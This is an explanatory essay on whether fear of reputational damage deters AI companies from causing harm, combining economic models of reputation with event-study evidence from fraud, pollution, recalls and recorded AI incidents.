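# When reputation can deter AI harms: visibility, attribution and timing

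## When does fear for its reputation stop a firm from causing harm?

A firm that depends on other people's trust has a reason to avoid harming them, even when no law requires it. Customers who hear that a product is dangerous buy something else, lenders charge more, and good employees look for other jobs. Economists have studied this pressure for decades, mostly in markets for goods such as food, cars and medicines. It also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because much of what AI companies do about safety is voluntary. Leading developers have published frameworks for testing and restricting dangerous models, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether they follow them remain limited. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may face little penalty beyond damage to its reputation.

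How much a firm fears for its reputation depends on the harm. Suppose a company releases a chatbot that insults its users. Within hours, users post screenshots that show the company's name, and by the end of the week some customers have cancelled. Now suppose the same company, while training its next model, skips a test that would have caught a rare and dangerous tendency. Nobody outside the company sees this decision, which slightly raises the chance of a disaster some years later. If the disaster happens, other firms will by then have adapted the model and built products on it, and the managers who skipped the test may have left. Fear for its reputation therefore gives the company a strong reason to fix the chatbot but perhaps almost no reason to run the test.

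### What a reputation is worth

Economists define a firm's reputation as the value of the favourable terms it enjoys because others trust it. A trusted firm can charge more, borrow more cheaply and hire more easily. Its counterparties are the people who deal with it by choice, such as customers, investors, suppliers and employees. When they trust it less, the firm suffers a reputational penalty, which is the business it loses and the worse terms it must accept. The penalty excludes fines and court-ordered damages, since the firm would owe those even if its counterparties trusted it as much as before.

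In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when reputation is enough to keep a firm honest. They assume that no court enforces promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. In their model, a firm promises high quality, buyers cannot check the quality before they pay, and the firm can save money by delivering something worse. If it does, every buyer knows by the next period and never forgets, and the firm never again sells anything that buyers would have to take on trust.

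Even with buyers this well informed, the firm may cheat. Under perfect competition the price only just covers the cost of production, so an honest firm earns nothing beyond its costs, loses nothing when its customers leave, and does better to cheat once and exit the market. Honesty is more profitable only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profits from being trusted, discounted to today, exceed the one-time gain from cheating. Suppose a firm earns an extra $10 million a year because buyers trust it. At an interest rate of 5%, those future profits are worth $200 million today, so the firm would lose by giving them up for a one-time gain of $150 million. At 10%, they are worth only $100 million, so cheating for the same gain would be more profitable.

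Klein and Leffler compare the extra price that consumers pay for good behaviour to "protection money". Rivals want to earn it too, so competition pushes firms to spend it on things like advertising and expensive signs. This spending works like collateral because what it buys becomes worthless if the customers leave.

The argument depends on assumptions that matter directly for AI. One is that buyers know which firm made each product. When they don't, Klein and Leffler observe, every firm in the industry loses sales, so the firm that cheated bears only part of the cost. Another is that the firm expects to make later sales. If everyone knows when its last period in business will be, no price premium can keep it honest in that period, because it has no future sales to protect. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality in the last period. The firm then has no premium to protect in the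 period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. The premium can still keep the firm honest if the end date is uncertain.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) likewise found that good products must sell above cost, or sellers will cut quality and make a profit before buyers notice. The working paper behind that article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), derives this premium as the interest rate per period times the cost the seller would save by dropping to the minimum quality. If a good product costs $100 to make and a minimal one $60, and interest is 5% a period, the premium is $2.

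That figure assumes that buyers learn the true quality after one period. Shapiro also considered slower learning. With the same numbers, the premium has to rise to about $25 if buyers learn the true quality only after ten periods. If the delay stays at one period but buyers have only a 30% chance of observing the true quality, the premium has to be about $6.70. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of a trait that buyers struggle to detect even after purchase. A related article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982), showed that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality with a lag. Sellers who set their quality once and for all choose a lower level than fully informed buyers would get.

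### Three conditions that multiply

Skimping on safety resembles cheating on quality, with one difference. A firm that ships shoddy goods knows that its buyers will receive shoddy goods, whereas a firm that skips a precaution only makes harm more likely. Adding that element of chance to the delays and missed detections in Shapiro's model suggests a rough test. Fear for its reputation will lead a firm to pay for a precaution costing c if

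d × v × a × δ^T × L > c

where

- d is the fall in the probability of harm that the precaution brings;
- v is visibility, the chance that people outside the firm learn of the harm;
- a is attribution, the chance that those people trace the harm to the firm;
- δ (delta) is the yearly discount factor, or what a dollar due in a year is worth to the firm today;
- T is the delay in years between the firm's decision and the penalty;
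- L is the loss, meaning the size of the reputational penalty when it arrives.

This expected-value sketch is much cruder than the models above, but it combines the three conditions (visibility, attribution and timing).

Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the probability of harm from, say, 20% to 10%. The firm would lose $1 billion of reputation if it were blamed for the harm, and it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. If outsiders were certain to discover the harm immediately and blame the right firm, the precaution would save the firm an expected $100 million. The table shows how much of that value remains when these conditions are not fully met.

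| Type of harm | v | a | T (years) | Value of the precaution to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible scandal | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.25 | $83m |
| Hidden, diffuse, slow harm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | $3m |
| Visible, but diffuse and slow | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | $9m |
| Visible and traceable, but slow | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | $30m |
| Visible and quick, but diffuse | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 | $26m |
| Traceable and quick, but hidden | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.25 | $28m |

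Against the scandal the precaution pays, with $33 million to spare. Against the hidden harm it comes nowhere near. Better detection triples its value and still leaves it at $9 million. Adding reliable tracing brings it to $30 million, which is too little, because ten years of discounting shrink each dollar of penalty to 35 cents. In fact, repairing any two of the three conditions leaves the firm better off skipping the precaution. The factors multiply, so one that stays small holds down the whole product however good the others are. (With a cheaper precaution, of course, two repairs might do.)

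In the scandal case, halving the probability of harm from 20% to 10% saves the firm $83 million in expected penalties, and halving the chance that anyone finds out saves the same amount. A firm that cares only about its reputation will therefore choose whichever is cheaper, safety or secrecy. The sketch probably overstates the benefit of secrecy a little, because it holds L fixed, and a firm may lose more trust over a harm it tried to hide.

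Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, arrive at a similar list by looking at what consumers notice. They expect the market's response to weaken when losses are small or rare, hard to trace to a product, delayed until many years after its use, or concealed. Sales may then fall only modestly or not at all. By contrast, the juice maker Odwalla's sales of natural juices dropped by 90% in 1996 after bacteria in some of its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. The illness was obvious, its source was known, and sales fell quickly.

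### How reputation differs from liability and regulation

Reputation, liability and regulation can each make a firm careful. A reputational penalty comes from the people and companies that do business with the firm, each of whom decides separately whether to continue. They don't need evidence that would satisfy a court, and they can be wrong. Audi's car sales fell by 69% after reports in the mid-1980s of sudden acceleration, although, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, there may have been no mechanical fault. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, which courts enforce after the harm occurs. It protects customers and also third parties, meaning people who do no business with the firm, whose injuries market forces do little to punish. A fisherman can sue over an oil spill even if he has never bought the company's oil. But someone still has to notice the injury, identify the firm and prove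 the connection, so liability shares some of reputation's weaknesses. Regulation sets requirements in advance. A regulator with the power to inspect can punish a firm for skipping a required test even if nobody gets hurt, but the regulator has to know enough to require the right test.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the full harm, whether it would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run. Reputation still matters when the law applies. Polinsky and Shavell argue that if journalists and regulators don't notice a drug's side effects until patients sue, the lawsuits can create the publicity that cuts the drug's sales. Litigation can thus raise v and a in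 the inequality.

### The claim about catastrophic AI risk

A catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes or enables mass death, or damage on a comparable scale. The claim to test is that such risks fail all three conditions at once. Outsiders can't see a small rise in the probability of disaster, because it happens inside a company and has no victims until the disaster comes. The harm may involve a developer that built the model, a deployer that put it into a product, and a user who misused it, so blame is easy to dispute. And any penalty comes long after the decision that led to it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports part of this reasoning. It notes that society, rather than developers, may bear many potential AI harms, and that economic theory suggests firms invest too little in prevention when consequences lag far behind actions.

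Attribution can be a problem even for everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot occasionally gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Safety training makes such accidents rarer at a predictable rate, so the agencies invest in it. Competition generally leads them to invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

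Tsoy assumes that the developer, by contrast, loses no reputation directly, because it does not fully control how other firms train and deploy its model and is therefore hard to hold responsible. The developer benefits from safety only through the fees that the agencies pay, which do not capture the whole benefit, so it may invest too little in safety. The assumption of no direct reputational loss suits a developer that sells to other businesses better than one that also runs a chatbot under its own name. Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors and expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

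Larger harms are probably even harder to trace to a particular developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that, without significant changes to the law, developers are unlikely to face liability for various harms that emerge from interactions among many AI agents, because causation is difficult to attribute. Customers can withdraw their trust on weaker evidence than a court needs, but they still need some idea of whom to distrust. The same paper warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant, could devastate the whole sector. Fear of such an accident may still leave developers taking less care than their common interest requires, because each weighs only its own share of the damage and ignores what its rivals would lose.

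Polinsky and Shavell, however, expect reputation to matter most for large firms with widely sold products, several product lines and long time horizons, partly because journalists and regulators watch such products closely. The biggest AI developers fit much of that description. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that releasing risky models could damage users' trust and a company's reputation, giving companies stronger incentives for safety than short-term competition would imply. It also reports a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so the case that reputation makes AI developers more careful rests largely on theory and on evidence from other industries.

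People would notice a catastrophe, but they cannot easily see the risk beforehand, while there is still time to punish the firm for running it. Suppose, generously, that outsiders would also trace the disaster to its source, so that visibility v is 0.9 and attribution a is 0.95, with a delay of ten years. With these values, the precaution in the worked example was worth $30 million. But a single precaution against a rare disaster might lower its probability by one in a thousand instead of one in ten, which would make the precaution worth about $300,000. To justify spending $50 million on it, the reputational loss would have to reach roughly $168 billion, which is more than most firms have to lose.

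## Which harms have cost firms their reputation in other industries?

The $1 billion reputational loss in the worked example above was an assumption. Since the 1980s, economists have estimated actual reputational losses for hundreds of companies, mostly from share prices, and these vary greatly with the type of harm. Companies that deceive investors or customers tend to lose far more from damaged trust than from fines. Companies that pollute seem to lose little beyond fines and clean-up costs, even after a national newspaper has reported the pollution.

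### Estimating lost trust from a share price

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. If news of misconduct makes them expect fewer customers or more expensive loans, the price falls straight away, long before the lost sales appear in the accounts. An event study measures this fall. Share prices move every day for other reasons, so the researcher first estimates how the share usually moves with the stock market as a whole, then calculates how far it departs from that pattern when the news breaks. Economists call the departure an abnormal return:

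AR = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's return. Researchers estimate α (alpha) and β (beta), which describe the share's usual behaviour, from about a year of earlier prices. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the share should fall by 1.2% on a day when the market falls by 1%. If the share falls by 5% instead, the abnormal return is −3.8%. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case some investors heard early or reacted late. They also average over many companies, so that unrelated news about any one of them matters less.

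Part of the fall reflects the fines and damages that investors expect the company to pay. Researchers subtract these and treat the remainder as the reputational penalty. If the company was worth $10 billion, an abnormal return of −3.8% is a loss of $380 million. Subtracting a $50 million fine and $30 million in compensation leaves an estimated reputational penalty of $300 million.

When a company has exaggerated its profits, an estimate of its reputational loss must also exclude the fall in share price that corrects the earlier overpricing, which would happen even if everyone trusted the company as much as before. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, allowed for this when they studied 585 American enforcement actions over misleading accounts, begun between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out.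 For a company worth $1 billion, that is $380 million, of which, on the study's average breakdown, about $93 million would be the correction to the accounts, $33 million the expected legal penalties, and $253 million lost reputation. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

Lost reputation is estimated as what remains after the other losses are subtracted, so any error in those losses carries over into the estimate. American cases are especially difficult because a press rumour, an investigation, formal charges and private lawsuits may follow one another over several years, and the researcher has to judge how much of the eventual bill investors had foreseen at each stage. The method also treats legal and reputational penalties as separate. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that they are not independent, because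 observers judge a wrongdoer's conduct in light of the penalty it could expect. A company that breaks a rule despite the threat of a huge fine may look more reckless than one that breaks a rule nobody enforces. The remainder therefore estimates how much trust a company lost under the law as it stood, not how much it would have lost with no law.

### Fraud and pollution

Fraud against customers follows a similar pattern to false accounts. Karpoff and Lott found in 1993 that lost reputation made up over 90% of the penalties for companies that defrauded private parties. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) cites that result and gives the example of Beech-Nut, which lost money after its apple juice for infants turned out to be coloured sugar water.

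They then applied the same method to pollution, using 283 cases from 1980 to 1991 found through the index of the *Wall Street Journal*. In one, a Kerr-McGee storage tank ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma, and nearby residents sued. In another, regulators accused the chemical company FMC of giving them false data about how much carbon tetrachloride it had released into a West Virginia river. First reports of an allegation cut share prices by an average of 1.58%. But the legal penalties were about as large as the losses in share value, so almost none of the loss could be attributed to reputation.

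Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) reached the same conclusion with a larger sample in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. Mirova's summary of the paper for investors gives the main figures. The sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when a newspaper first reported an allegation. In cases where the researchers knew the penalties, the penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the average share-price loss was 0.62%. So on average, the legal penalties were more than enough to explain what shareholders lost.

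When the researchers left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the share-price loss did appear to be reputational, but they could not distinguish this amount statistically from zero. That result is consistent with a modest reputational penalty, but not with one close to the losses from fraud. Whatever the type of harm, the share-price loss was also larger when the eventual fine or damage award was larger, as one would expect if investors were mainly estimating the legal bill.

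Poor visibility, unclear attribution and a long delay before exposure cannot explain the small loss. A newspaper had reported each violation and linked it to a particular company, and the researchers started measuring when the report appeared. Customers, lenders and employees still seem to have carried on much as before.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the original finding on the old data, then repeated the analysis on more recent violations. Share prices fell by less than in the earlier period, and the average reputational penalty was again statistically insignificant. (Wehrly worked on both studies, so the replication was not fully independent.) Brady (2018), in *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the thesis behind the replication, suggests that investors had begun to pay more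 attention to companies' environmental records and so were less surprised by new violations. The replication also found that legal penalties had shrunk relative to the companies' market values, so a simpler possible explanation for the smaller falls is that investors mainly respond to the expected legal bill.

### The same regulator, different victims

Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides who the victims are. Evidence from British finance allows a narrower comparison, because almost all the penalties came from one regulator, the Financial Services Authority, with a few from the London Stock Exchange. It also mostly avoids the problem of news arriving in stages. During the 2000s, both bodies normally kept investigations secret until they had established misconduct and set the fine, and British shareholders almost never sued afterwards, so investors usually learned about the misconduct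 and its full legal cost on the same day.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, collected all 341 announcements from January 2001 to January 2011. They excluded those about individuals or unlisted companies. They then removed cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation was still unknown, or something else might have moved the share price, leaving 40 cases.

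In 26 of the cases, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products. These companies' shares lost an average of 2.62% over three days, of which fines and compensation explained only 0.31 percentage points. The remaining 2.31 percentage points would be worth about £545 million to a company of the sample's average size, although larger companies tended to lose proportionately less. In the other 14 cases, the harm fell on third parties, as when banks failed to carry out required checks against money laundering. Share prices in these cases rose by 0.24%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator had not found a wrong against customers, which would have been worse.

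| Study | Conduct | Cases | Fall in share value | Legal penalties | Reputational part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpoff and colleagues | Misleading accounts | 585 | 38% | about 3% | about 25% |
| Armour and colleagues | Wrongs against customers or investors | 26 | 2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| Armour and colleagues | Wrongs against third parties | 14 | none (rose 0.24%) | 0.19% | none found |
| Karpoff and colleagues | Environmental violations | 478 (148 with known fines) | 0.62% | 2.26% | not distinguishable from zero |

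Across all 40 British cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41% of the company's value. This was about nine times the fines, the ratio the paper emphasises, but only about five times the fines and compensation combined.

The extra loss seems to reflect lost trust rather than lost profit. A company that has to stop selling an unsuitable product also loses the profit it was making from it, and investors would mark down the shares for that reason alone. But if this explained the extra loss, the losses should be larger where the misconduct had clearly been profitable, and Armour and colleagues found no such difference.

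The third-party result is weaker than it looks. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but with only 14 third-party cases, the data are still compatible with a true average fall of around 2%. Half of those cases were failures to report transactions properly, which rarely leave an identifiable victim, so investors may have reacted little because the offences seemed minor. The pollution studies don't have this problem, since they include serious harms such as the release of radioactive gas over Oklahoma. The two bodies of evidence are more convincing together than either is alone.

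In 2009 *The Times* complained that companies regarded the British regulator's fines as just another cost of doing business. On this evidence, it was wrong about companies that cheated their customers but may have been right about banks that neglected money laundering. Companies that harmed third parties, including those banks, also paid less in total because the regulator awarded no compensation to the people affected. Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded in a VoxEU article that regulatory penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties.

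### Why customers rarely act for strangers

Lott and colleagues explain the contrast using the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they don't buy electroplating, so they have no business to take elsewhere. The company's customers could leave, but they have no direct reason to, because the dumping doesn't make the product worse. Customers who switch suppliers after discovering that the company lied about the quality of its plating are mostly protecting themselves, because their next order might be defective.

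Reputation therefore depends not only on visibility, attribution and timing but also on whether the injured people, or people who fear the same injury, deal with the firm. This counterparty condition affects L in the previous section's inequality. If it is not met, L can be close to zero even when outsiders discover the harm and trace it to the firm the same day.

Lott and colleagues also set out the opposing case, that harming strangers can damage a company's reputation. Consumers who care about the environment may boycott a polluter, and a waste company with a bad record may have to pay more to build its next incinerator. Customers might also infer that a company willing to falsify its pollution data would cut corners on its products. These effects are plausible. Polluters' share prices give little sign that they are large on average, but a few companies may still have suffered badly.

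The self-protection argument applies only when leaving a firm makes the customer safer, which may not be true for very large risks. A passenger who distrusts one airline can fly with another. But a person who fears that an AI developer will cause a disaster gains almost no protection by cancelling a subscription, because the disaster could harm non-customers too. Even customers who expect to be among the victims would have little selfish reason to leave.

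### Recalls, plane crashes and an oil spill

With product recalls, the people in danger are the firm's own customers, so the counterparty condition predicts a large loss. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated in 1985 that drug and car recalls cost companies about twelve times as much in market value as in direct expenses. But when Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988, they found little evidence that shareholders had lost significantly. Sales figures support the prediction more directly, at least in dramatic cases. In two cases that Polinsky and Shavell describe, demand for Odwalla's juice and Audi's cars collapsed because buyers feared that the products would hurt them.

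Plane crashes provide a sharper test of whether harming customers is enough to damage a firm's reputation, because the victims are customers whatever the cause. Mitchell and Maloney found in 1989 that investors reacted significantly when the airline was at fault but not when it was blameless. This fits the idea that passengers care about how safe the airline's future flights will be. A crash caused by a badly trained pilot suggests that the next flight may be dangerous too, but passengers learn little about future risk from a crash the airline could not have prevented.

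The oil company BP is a harder case for the theory. In 2010 one of its wells in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, causing an enormous spill. BP's shares fell steeply, but the company also faced vast clean-up costs and legal claims, so sales at filling stations are a better measure of lost trust than the share price. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2020), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, found that BP stations sold 4.2% less fuel in the month after the spill and that their margins fell by 2.9 cents a gallon, even though drivers had no reason to think the spill had made BP's petrol worse.

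So some customers do punish a firm for harming other people, and the counterparty condition is a strong tendency with exceptions. However, BP's stations lost only about 4% of their sales after one of the most heavily publicised environmental disasters in history, whereas Odwalla lost 90% of its natural juice sales. Juice and petrol are very different products, and a driver may put up with a disliked brand because its station is nearby, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

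BP had also run a green advertising campaign, "Beyond Petroleum", for much of the decade before the spill. Barrage and colleagues found that prices fell significantly less where BP had advertised more beforehand. They conclude that companies may have an incentive to buy green advertising without investing in environmental care. BP's advertising seems to have worked more like insurance than like the collateral Klein and Leffler described, which a firm forfeits when it misbehaves. A firm that worries about its reputation can therefore choose secrecy or publicity over safety, the only one of the three that protects other people.

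The spill also hurt companies that had not caused it. Heflin and Wallace (2017), in *The BP Oil Spill*, studied the share prices of other oil and gas firms drilling in American waters and found smaller losses among those that had disclosed more about their environmental practices. Investors may have expected stricter rules for the whole industry or wondered which other companies were taking similar risks. A share-price fall after an accident can therefore reflect much more than the public's judgement of the company concerned.

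### What share prices leave out

An event study can only include misconduct that somebody discovered. Karpoff and colleagues acknowledge this in their study of misleading accounts and roughly estimate how many offenders get caught. Over the years they studied, the number of enforcement actions was about 40% of the number of companies that corrected their published accounts. If every correction reflected misconduct, the chance of being caught would be around 40%, and if half of the corrections were innocent, it would be 80%. Neither figure accounts for companies that misled investors and never corrected their accounts. A penalty of 25% of a company's value is frightening if detection is likely, but it may not deter a manager who expects to get away with misconduct.

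Event studies also need a share price. Ninety-six of the 585 companies in the accounting study were missing from the main database of American share prices, and Armour and colleagues had to drop every unlisted company from theirs. The method cannot cover an AI developer while it is private. Such a firm can still lose customers and staff, but outsiders have no daily price to estimate the damage from.

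Even among listed companies, estimates of reputational loss depend on which cases researchers study. Armour and colleagues cite Haslem, Hutton and Smith, who studied a large sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than earlier researchers had. This is probably because the sample included less serious cases that regulators and class-action lawyers had not pursued. Published averages may therefore overstate the reputational loss from typical misconduct.

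The greatest difficulty is that a loss after the event doesn't prove that the prospect of it changed anyone's behaviour beforehand. If fear for its reputation persuades a company to behave well, there is no event to study, so these samples contain only the companies that fear failed to stop. Another difficulty is that shareholders bear the loss, while managers make the decisions. Karpoff and colleagues cite conflicting research on whether directors suffer personally. Some studies found little evidence that fraud lawsuits damage directors' reputations, while another found that outside directors of the companies involved lose seats on other boards.

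There is little direct evidence on whether reputational damage makes firms more careful, and it is mixed. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline share prices after accidents but concluded that these gave airlines no direct motive to become safer. They attributed the movements to investors using airline shares for short-term gains. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer later injuries and recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. Lost trust may have been one reason, but large recalls are also expensive, and engineers learn from them what went wrong. These carmakers improved after their defects had come to light, so their improvement is not evidence that fear of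 a recall had made them careful beforehand.

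## Which AI failures have cost the companies behind them?

In older industries, companies lost trust mainly when they wronged their own customers or investors. The record for AI is shorter and patchier, but it shows a similar pattern. It consists largely of what listed companies tell investors about AI, how their share prices move after a failure, and a few well-documented scandals. Companies expect AI that doesn't work to hurt their business, and sometimes it does. They seem to expect almost no damage to their business from AI that harms the public at large.

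### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in America must tell investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would think important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. They disclose these risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, and can face legal liability if the disclosures mislead. They don't have to mention harm to other people unless it could also hurt investors, through lost customers, lawsuits or fines. The AI risks in a company's filings are therefore a rough guide to the AI harms it expects to pay for.

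In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these warnings with harms that had occurred. They gathered 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 from three public databases, along with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and their labels agreed closely with a human's on test samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company had not warned investors about that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing.

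In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors about that type of risk both before and after the incident. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and the freedom of the press, but Alphabet's filings contained no matching warning before or after.

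Across the whole sample, companies disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on AI systems, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The gap also appears within single companies, so differences in frankness between companies don't explain it. Alphabet had warned beforehand about the risk type in 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms, and Microsoft in 60% and none. The gap has widened over time. The share of system failures with no matching warning fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26, while the share for social harms stayed above 95%.

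The 2% figure depends on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. When they merged the 24 types into seven broad ones, the share of social harms that companies had disclosed rose to about 42%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to public information. The share for system failures stayed at 67%, so the gap narrowed to about 25 percentage points.

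Allmendinger and colleagues observe disclosures, which are an imperfect measure of costs. Some companies probably list risks because everyone else does. Companies began disclosing a new type of AI risk 972 times, and only 6% of these disclosures came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Nearly all of the new disclosures came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI risk became a common topic. A very large company may also leave out a real cost because it is small relative to its revenue. Amazon had a matching warning in force for just 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of its 72, although their AI systems had injured workers or failed users.

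Fraud is an exception among the harms one would expect to worry investors. In 42% of fraud and scam incidents, the company never disclosed the risk. Many of these incidents involved outsiders misusing a system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. The people who lost money may well have been Facebook users, and so counterparties of its owner, Meta, but a victim can blame the scammer, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Evidently, harming its own customers need not cost a company anything if they hold somebody else responsible.

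Before 2024, companies had disclosed no matching risk in 85% of the incidents in which AI demeaned or misrepresented a social group. Since then, the share has been 3%. Companies may have come to expect complaints, lawsuits or new rules, but the timing fits the general surge in AI warnings equally well.

Companies reported the incident themselves in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). Journalists or other outsiders uncovered almost all the rest. The sample also leaves out private companies, which is a serious gap for studying frontier AI. OpenAI has had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic and X also rank high, but none of the three makes the filings required for the comparison.

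### The few failures with a price attached

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, used a stricter test by searching for particular events instead of types of risk. For each of 307 incidents at 21 listed companies, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months. Companies described the incident itself in four cases and a resulting legal matter in three more. In the other 300, they included only general language about AI risk or nothing.

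Two of the seven cases involved large sums. Zillow, a property website, took charges of roughly $304 million when it closed a business that relied on an algorithm to buy and resell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its robotaxi company, which had suspended its service. A Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in October 2023, and by early November Cruise had recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

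Neither sum measures a reputational penalty. Zillow's algorithm harmed Zillow itself, which had to write down the value of the houses it had bought and would have taken that loss even if every customer had gone on trusting it. Cruise's losses combine the cost of an idle business with the cost of any trust it lost. Losses like these give a company strong reasons to want AI that works, but those reasons would exist even if nobody cared about reputations.

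In their filings, companies described none of the sample's 57 errors by generative AI, which produces text or images, and none of its 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content. They also described none of the 58 incidents in which the listed company had developed the AI but had not deployed it. Companies described only seven incidents in all, so that last result could easily be chance, but it fits Tsoy's claim that developers lose little reputation over failures in other firms' products. When a company leaves an error out of its filings, this suggests that the cost was too small for investors to need to know, though there may still have been one.

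### Share prices after an AI failure

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. This order suggests that investors may care more about whether customers will keep paying than about how badly people were hurt, since a ranking by harm would presumably put safety first. Wrong answers make a product worse for everyone who uses it, whereas a system that treats one group unfairly may still work well for most of its buyers. The people it treats unfairly are often job applicants or borrowers, who didn't choose the system and can't cancel it.

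Small companies lost proportionately more than large ones, as they did after British financial misconduct. An embarrassing failure is therefore a weaker threat to a company like Alphabet than to a start-up with one product. Song and colleagues also found larger falls in recent years, so investors may be taking these failures more seriously.

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of chatbot failures, lists a 2023 error by Google's Bard as its biggest financial loss. Bard got a fact wrong in a promotional video Google published, and the error contributed to a fall in Alphabet's shares that wiped out about $100 billion in market value. The error had harmed nobody. Investors may have cared less about the mistake itself than about the possibility that Google was falling behind its rivals in AI. A manager who learned from this episode would check the next video more carefully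 but might also rush the next product.

The largest average loss comes from the smallest sample, the five American companies examined in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024). The paper found that AI incidents cut their share prices by an average of 21.04% relative to the expected path, about eight times the fall for British financial companies that had wronged their own customers or investors. In a sample this small, a single collapse can produce such a figure. If one company lost 85% of its value and the other four lost 5% each, the average would be 21%. The companies with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than others, and some may have been in trouble already. The finding is a reason to study more banks, but the 21% figure is weak evidence of how large the losses usually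 are.

Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang found in a 2026 article, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. The smaller reaction does not necessarily mean a smaller total loss, since investors who had read the disclosure may have marked the shares down earlier. Company size may also explain part of the difference, because a few of the largest companies make most of the relevant disclosures and large companies lose proportionately less anyway.

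But many of the warnings are so vague that investors can hardly have learned much from them. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 94 incidents against the warnings matched to them, and one coder found that 43 of the matches rested on a general remark about the company's AI or on a passage about a different system. Microsoft, for instance, had told investors that AI algorithms may be flawed. If a sentence like that reduces the penalty for a later failure, a company can lower L in the inequality by publishing one, without making its product any safer.

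Ethical failures in AI can also hurt the companies that buy from the firm responsible, as Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed with an event study in *When AI ethics fail and trigger negative spillovers on customer firms*. A business that expects to suffer for its supplier's failures has a reason to choose a careful supplier.

Rivals can suffer too. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, argue that people tend to see generative AI products as much alike, and so treat one company's scandal as a sign of problems with all of them. They point out that Cruise's accident led to wider distrust of self-driving cars. They offer examples rather than measured losses, but the effect would weaken deterrence because, as Klein and Leffler argued, the firm at fault bears only part of the loss.

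### Failures that companies corrected within weeks

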